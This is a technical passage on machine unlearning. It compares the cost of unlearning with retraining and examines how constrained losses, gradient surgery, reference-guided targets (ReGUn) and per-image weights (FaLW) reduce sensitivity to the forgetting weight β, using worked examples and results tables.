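Published speed-ups usually cover one unlearning run at a setting the researchers already know. The next table shows how many unlearning runs would take as long as retraining once. The first two rows come from a class-forgetting experiment on Tiny ImageNet by Almudévar and Ortega, who report similar speed-ups for random samples. The other rows come from Dolgova and Stich's timings on CIFAR-100, where retraining took about 26 minutes.

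| Method | Unlearning runs per retraining |
|---|---|
| Adapter, zero-shot | 757 |
| Adapter, standard | 233 |
| Gradient ascent | about 870 |
| Influence unlearning | 52 |
| Random labels | 10 |
| Labels from a small network | 7 |
| SalUn | 4 |

Tuning the adapter takes much less time than retraining the model once. Testing twelve combinations of β and depth with five seeds each requires 60 runs, which together take about 26% as long as one retraining in the standard setting and 8% in the zero-shot setting. The procedure above requires only 11 runs (four values in the first sweep, three to refine the limit and four repeats of the chosen value), which take about 5% as long as a retraining. The adapter also adds about a microsecond to every later prediction.

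For slower methods, the same 11 runs can take longer than retraining the model once. With random labels they would take slightly longer, and with SalUn about two and a half times as long. The 27 trials that Dorna and colleagues allowed each language-model method would take nearly as long as three retrainings if each trial took the same share of retraining time as random labels does on CIFAR-100. Retraining a large language model from scratch takes far more compute than retraining a small image classifier, so the comparison is more favorable to unlearning for language models.

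Tuning is easier to justify if one setting works for many requests. Muizz and colleagues chose settings using five classes per dataset, then removed three other classes that had caused problems for SSD in earlier work. All three of their methods stayed within 1.3 points of the retrained model. Settings may therefore work across requests on the same dataset even when they fail on a different one.

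An organization that expects many requests could calibrate β with a single retraining. It would draw a random practice forget set, retrain without it, tune β against the retrained model, and reuse that β for later random sets of the same size. At the standard adapter's speed, ten requests would then take about as long as 1.1 retrainings instead of ten. This plan is an inference, and it assumes that real requests resemble a random draw. People who ask for deletion may have more in common with one another than randomly chosen people do, and the total forget set grows with every request, so the organization would need to recalibrate from time to time.

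Avoiding retraining is useful only if the model forgets enough at the safe setting. On CIFAR-10, the standard adapter forgot very little and retraining can take less than an hour, so retraining is the better choice for a single request.

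## Can a method be built so that one weight matters less?

Several methods depend less on a fixed forgetting weight than Almudévar and Ortega's adapter does. Some adjust the weight during training, and others use a forget loss that does less harm when it dominates. Each replaces β with other settings, which can also be chosen badly. The evidence is strongest for two methods that use held-out images to judge when a sample has been forgotten, because researchers tested both on random or nearly random forget sets.

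### A ceiling on the retain loss

A trained model's retain loss is already low when unlearning starts, so a method only needs to keep it from rising much. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, use this to replace the two-term loss with a constrained problem for language models:

minimize L_forget, subject to L_retain ≤ c

The ceiling c is the highest retain loss that the engineer will accept. Entesari and colleagues set it a chosen percentage above the original model's retain loss. To solve the problem, they combine the two losses in a Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ that can't be negative:

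L_forget + λ (L_retain − c)

They first train for a while with λ fixed. After that, every round updates the network's weights and then the multiplier:

new weights = old weights − η · (gradient of L_forget + λ · gradient of L_retain)

new λ = max(0, λ + κ (L_retain − c))

Here η is the network's learning rate and κ is the multiplier's step size. The multiplier λ rises while the retain loss is above the ceiling and falls while the loss is below it. Dividing the Lagrangian by λ gives the usual two-term loss with β = 1/λ, so the method in effect adjusts β throughout training.

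In an invented example, let x measure how far forgetting has gone, from 0 to 1, with L_forget = ½(1 − x)² and L_retain = 0.10 + ½x². A ceiling 20% above the starting retain loss is 0.12. For a given λ, the best value of x is 1/(1 + λ). The table shows the results when κ is 40 and each round finds this best value.

| Round | λ | x | Retain loss | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 5.20 |
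| 2 | 5.20 | 0.16 | 0.113 | 4.92 |
| 3 | 4.92 | 0.17 | 0.114 | 4.69 |
| Limit | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 4.00 |

The retain loss exceeds its ceiling in the first round, so the multiplier λ jumps and the model forgets much less in the second. λ then falls slowly until the retain loss reaches exactly 0.12. An engineer using a fixed weight would have had to guess β = 0.25 to get the same result.

If a coding error multiplied the forget loss by 512, λ would settle at 2,048 instead of 4, and the final x would be the same. This is the main advantage of a ceiling for a method whose two losses may be on different scales. But λ would rise by at most 19 per round, so it would take more than a hundred rounds to reach 2,048. The model would be far above the ceiling for many of those rounds, and a deep network might not recover fully. The starting value of λ and the step size κ therefore still matter.

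Entesari and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed the best existing ones on two language-model benchmarks. In one, which uses fictional authors, the forget set contains everything about certain people, so the task is closer to forgetting a class than to forgetting random samples. Their forget loss also pushes the model toward equal probabilities, which is the wrong target for random samples even if the ceiling protects the retained data perfectly.

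A percentage ceiling also suits image classifiers poorly, so their ceiling would have to be an absolute number. Almudévar and Ortega's retain loss can start at exactly zero, in which case a ceiling 10% above it would also be zero. The adapter could then forget only what it could remove without changing any retained feature. An image classifier that labels all its training images correctly has a similar problem, because its starting loss is usually tiny.

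The augmented Lagrangian in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* responds faster to damage. It maximizes the training loss on the forget set and requires the retain loss to stay at its original value. If v is the change in the retain loss, each step minimizes

−(training loss on the forget set) + λv + ½kv²

and then adds kv to λ. The weight on the retain gradient is λ + kv. With k = 10 and v = 0.05, this weight is already 0.5 when λ is zero, and it is 1.0 one round later if v has not changed.

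The results hardly changed when the penalty coefficient k was 5, 10 or 20. That is encouraging, but k varied only fourfold, while Almudévar and Ortega varied β a thousandfold. The experiments also tested subclass forgetting, such as removing one of the five kinds of image in a broad CIFAR-100 group. The constraint covers only retained images that are unlike the forget set, and a second stage repairs performance on the similar ones. This division is hard to apply to a random forget set, where nearly every retained image resembles some forgotten images.

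The second stage revealed a weakness of constraints on average losses. The researchers held the average loss on the forget set steady while repairing similar retained images, but accuracy on the forget set still rose. Some forgotten images became easy again while others became harder, which kept the average the same. For example, losses of 2 and 2 have the same average as losses of 0 and 4, but the network classifies an image with zero loss correctly and with certainty. The researchers addressed this by sorting both lists of losses and penalizing the squared differences between them. A ceiling on the average retain loss has the same weakness.

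### Limiting the damage at each step

Gradient surgery changes the direction of each training step instead of the loss. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, start from the gradients of the forget loss, g_f, and the retain loss, g_r. The network's weights move by the learning rate times −d, so ordinary forgetting would use d = g_f. Zhou and colleagues choose the d closest to g_f that satisfies

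g_r · d ≥ −ε

For a small step, this means that the retain loss rises by at most about the learning rate times the tolerance ε. The solution is

d = g_f + λ g_r, where λ = max(0, (−g_r · g_f − ε) / ‖g_r‖²)

Suppose g_r = (0, 2) and g_f = (3, −1). Their inner product is −2, so following g_f alone would raise the retain loss. With ε = 0, λ is 0.5 and d = (3, 0), which removes all of the conflicting part. With ε = 1, λ is 0.25 and d = (3, −0.5), which leaves half of it.

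If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, there is nothing harmless left to keep. With g_f = (0, −1) and ε = 0, the step is zero and unlearning stops. With ε = 1, it is (0, −0.5). In general, as long as the conflict exceeds the tolerance, opposite gradients give

d = −ε g_r / ‖g_r‖²

The forgetting gradient no longer appears in the formula, so multiplying the forget loss by 512 would not change the step. Using gradient ascent to forget random samples should come close to this case, because it raises the same loss that the retain term lowers, on images similar to the retained ones. A tolerance of zero would prevent almost all forgetting, and a positive tolerance would largely determine how fast the model gets worse on the retained data.

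The tolerance ε limits how fast the retain loss can rise, but the total increase depends on the length of the run. Zhou and colleagues show that this total is at most roughly the learning rate times ε, summed over all steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ε = 0.05, 1,000 steps could raise the loss by about 0.5. The rule also doesn't bring the loss back down after an overshoot, as a ceiling would. An overshoot can happen on the first step, because a well-trained network has a retain gradient close to zero. The constraint then barely affects that step, and a large learning rate can raise the loss by more than the linear approximation predicts.

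Exact surgery requires two separate gradients at every step. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by adjusting λ according to the observed change in the retain loss:

new λ = λ + κ · ((rise in retain loss) / (learning rate) − ε)

They keep λ between zero and a maximum that the engineer sets. The next table shows their comparison for class forgetting with random labels, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

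| How the method combines the losses | Retain accuracy (training images) | Test accuracy | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 96.88% | 90.97% | – |
| Exact surgery | 99.25% | 93.70% | 76% |
| Approximate surgery | 99.69% | 94.29% | 17% |
| Retrained model | 100.00% | 94.68% | – |

Surgery recovered most of the lost accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the approximate version did better than the exact one because it is more stable when gradients come from small, noisy batches. But the fixed-weight version had lost only about three points of retain accuracy, so this comparison doesn't show whether surgery would prevent a collapse. It also doesn't show how to set ε for a random forget set.

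A method designed to reduce gradient conflicts can still leave a model with low accuracy on the data it should retain. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* tests another such method, LUR, on random-sample forgetting. On Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18, LUR's accuracy on retained training images was 3.9% after removing 1% of the data, 21.5% after removing 10% and 52.2% after removing 50%.

The smallest deletion unexpectedly did the most damage, which points to a cause other than conflict. LUR first prunes and reinitializes part of the network, and the number of training steps in these tests grew with the forget set. With batches of 128, this left about 80 steps to recover from the pruning after the smallest deletion and about 3,500 after the largest.

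### Predictions on unseen images as the target

The method proposed in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, ReGUn, keeps a fixed weight but changes what the forget loss aims for. It needs a set of held-out images that the model never trained on. For every batch of forgotten images, ReGUn draws held-out images with the same number from each class, runs the original network on them and averages its predictions into one set of probabilities, q. It then minimizes

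(1 − w) · (divergence of the predictions on forgotten images from q) + w · (training loss on retained images)

In the terms used so far, β = (1 − w)/w. The frozen original network works as well as a retrained one for computing q. After a random 10% of CIFAR-10 was removed, the average distance from the retrained model was 1.99 points when the original network computed q and 2.02 when a retrained one did.

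The paper presents q as the model's behavior on unseen data, in contrast to an artificial target such as equal probabilities. For a random forget set from CIFAR-10, the two targets are similar, because a random batch contains about equally many images of each class and q therefore gives each class about 10%. Every forgotten cat in the batch then has a target of about 10% "cat", although the network would usually be confident about an unseen cat.

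This target is still fairly safe. If the network can't tell forgotten images from retained ones, the prediction that minimizes the loss is

p = w · (true label) + (1 − w) · q

At w = 0.5, the true label gets a probability of about 55%. At w = 0.1, where β is 9, it gets 19% and every other label gets 9%, so the network still predicts the right label. This derivation is not in the paper, but it suggests that too high a weight would mostly lower the network's confidence, as with the equal-probability loss.

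The table shows ReGUn's results for a ResNet-18 after removing a random 10% of the training data, averaged over three runs. The attack compares the network's confidence in each image with that of four networks trained without the forget set, so the retrained model scores close to 50%.

| Dataset | Model | Retained training images | Forgotten images | Test images | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
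| CIFAR-10 | Original | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.3% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 100.0% | 94.3% | 93.8% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReGUn | 98.4% | 96.7% | 90.6% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 100.0% | 100.0% | 75.7% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 100.0% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ReGUn | 97.8% | 83.6% | 66.6% | 50.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Original | 100.0% | 100.0% | 59.3% | 80.8% |
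| Tiny ImageNet | Retrained | 100.0% | 58.6% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ReGUn | 98.7% | 67.3% | 51.1% | 48.6% |

ReGUn brought the attack score close to the retrained model's on all three datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy was 98.7% on retained images but only 67.3% on forgotten ones. A linear adapter on fixed features should be unable to produce such a gap, but ReGUn can because it changes the whole network, which has enough weights to memorize individual images.

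ReGUn was less accurate on test images than the retrained model, by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 to 8 points on the other datasets. Overall, ReGUn came closest to the retrained model on Tiny ImageNet, but other methods came closer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The researchers still tuned the learning rate and w for each dataset and forget-set size. In tests that removed 10% of the data, they also varied w from 0.1 to 0.9, which changes β 81-fold. With a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, ReGUn's test accuracy stayed relatively stable throughout, while many other methods lost accuracy as they forgot more. Of the four designs, ReGUn provides the best evidence that a forgetting weight can matter less when removing random samples, though the researchers did not extend the sweep until ReGUn failed.

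ReGUn was less predictable on large deletions. When the researchers removed half of Tiny ImageNet from the ResNet-18, its accuracy on forgotten images averaged 54.6%, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points over three runs, and its retain accuracy was 98.2%. In the same test, gradient ascent without any retained data collapsed to a retain accuracy of 0.47%, even though its attack score of 49.9% looked ideal.

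The held-out set can be small. The experiments reserved about 9% of the original training images, but on CIFAR-10 a thousandth of that set, or four or five images, worked almost as well as all 4,500. This supports the view that q contains little detailed information about unseen images when the forget set is random. The vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet needed more images. After it unlearned half the data, its accuracy on forgotten images was 33.6% with a thousandth of the held-out set and 48.8% with a hundredth, or about 90 images, compared with 48.3% for the retrained model.

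Someone has to reserve these images before training or collect new ones from the same distribution later. ReGUn also needs the retain set, so it can't replace Almudévar and Ortega's zero-shot method.

### A separate weight for each forgotten image

A single weight pushes equally hard on an image that the model has already forgotten and one that it still remembers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, give each forgotten image its own weight, which changes during training. They compare the network's probability for the image's true label, p, with its probabilities for unseen images of the same class. If these have mean m and standard deviation s, the weight for an evenly mixed forget set is

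weight = 1 + tanh((p − m) / s)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the weight stays between 0 and 2. Suppose unseen cats get an average probability of 70% for "cat", with a standard deviation of 15 points. A forgotten cat at 99% gets a weight of 1.96, one at 70% gets 1, and one at 40% gets 0.04. For uneven forget sets, Yu and colleagues add an exponent that makes the weights change more sharply in rare classes.

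The forgetting term also has an overall weight, but the formula reduces its effect. Suppose one image settles at a probability of about 62%, where its own weight is 0.5. If the overall weight rises tenfold and the opposing pull from the retain set stays the same, the image's own weight has to fall to 0.05, which happens at a probability of about 43%. The same increase could ruin a model with fixed weights, but here it lowers the image's probability by less than 20 percentage points.

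This protection can fail during utility collapse because Yu and colleagues calculate m and s from the current network, which changes as unlearning proceeds. If a high overall weight damages forgotten, retained and unseen cats together, p and m fall together. An image at the new average still gets a weight of 1, so the method keeps pushing the network to forget it. Damage is likely to spread this way with random samples. Calculating m and s once from the original network would keep the target fixed, as ReGUn's frozen network does. A limit on the retain loss would also help.

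Yu and colleagues tested a nearly random forget set containing 30% of CIFAR-100, with equal numbers from each class. They applied their weights to SalUn, which restricts random-label unlearning to selected network weights.

| Model | Retained training images | Forgotten images | Test images | Average gap from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.95% | 59.11% | 59.74% | 0 |
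| SalUn | 99.96% | 56.93% | 60.60% | 1.55 points |
| FaLW | 99.98% | 59.09% | 61.38% | 0.68 points |

FaLW corrected a small excess of forgetting by raising forget accuracy from two points below the retrained model's to almost exactly the same level. But SalUn already had nearly perfect retain accuracy, so there was no collapse to prevent. The average gap also includes a membership inference score that, for the retrained model, equals the share of forgotten images it misclassifies. Forget accuracy is therefore counted almost twice, which favors a method designed to match it.

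Most of the study concerns uneven forget sets, which may be more realistic because one person's data often belong to a few classes. FaLW also came closer than SalUn to the retrained model at every level of imbalance tested on CIFAR-100. Like ReGUn, it needs held-out images, and an engineer must still choose the overall weights on forgetting and retention.

### Whether a ceiling is easier to set than β

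A ceiling is easier to interpret than β if the retain loss is cross-entropy. When a network mislabels an image, its probability for the true label is at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. This gives a limit that holds for any number of classes:

share of retained images misclassified ≤ (average retain loss) / 0.69

An average loss of 0.0069 therefore guarantees at least 99% accuracy on the retained training images, on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. No value of β guarantees a given accuracy across datasets. The same loss limit also gives a starting value of ε for gradient surgery. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a total rise in loss of 0.0069 corresponds to ε = 0.00069. This conversion is approximate, so the engineer would still have to measure the loss.

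The guarantee applies to the loss over the whole retain set, so a low loss on a few batches is not enough. It doesn't cover test images, and the permitted 1% of errors could include every remaining couch in Dolgova and Stich's experiment. It also doesn't apply to Almudévar and Ortega's retain loss, which ignores labels. For their adapter, a ceiling could instead limit the average squared movement of retained features to a small fraction of the features' spread. This would at least remove the effect of the code's loss scaling.

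A strict ceiling can also block harmless changes. Under the formula for ReGUn's best prediction, a network with w = 0.8 gives the true CIFAR-10 label a probability of 82%. Its average loss is about 0.2, almost thirty times the ceiling of 0.0069, although it still classifies every image correctly. Many methods forget by lowering confidence, so a ceiling that guarantees accuracy may allow little forgetting. An engineer could raise the ceiling and check accuracy directly, but would then have to tune the ceiling.

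A ceiling also doesn't determine when forgetting should stop. If the forget loss keeps rewarding worse predictions, training will push the damage up to the ceiling. For random samples, an engineer could combine the ceiling with the earlier rule of matching the average losses on forgotten and held-out images.

To test whether any of these designs makes the weight matter less, researchers could remove a random 10% of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny ImageNet, multiply the forget loss by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and keep every other setting fixed. A successful design would keep both retain accuracy and the attack score nearly constant across all four weights, while still changing the original model.
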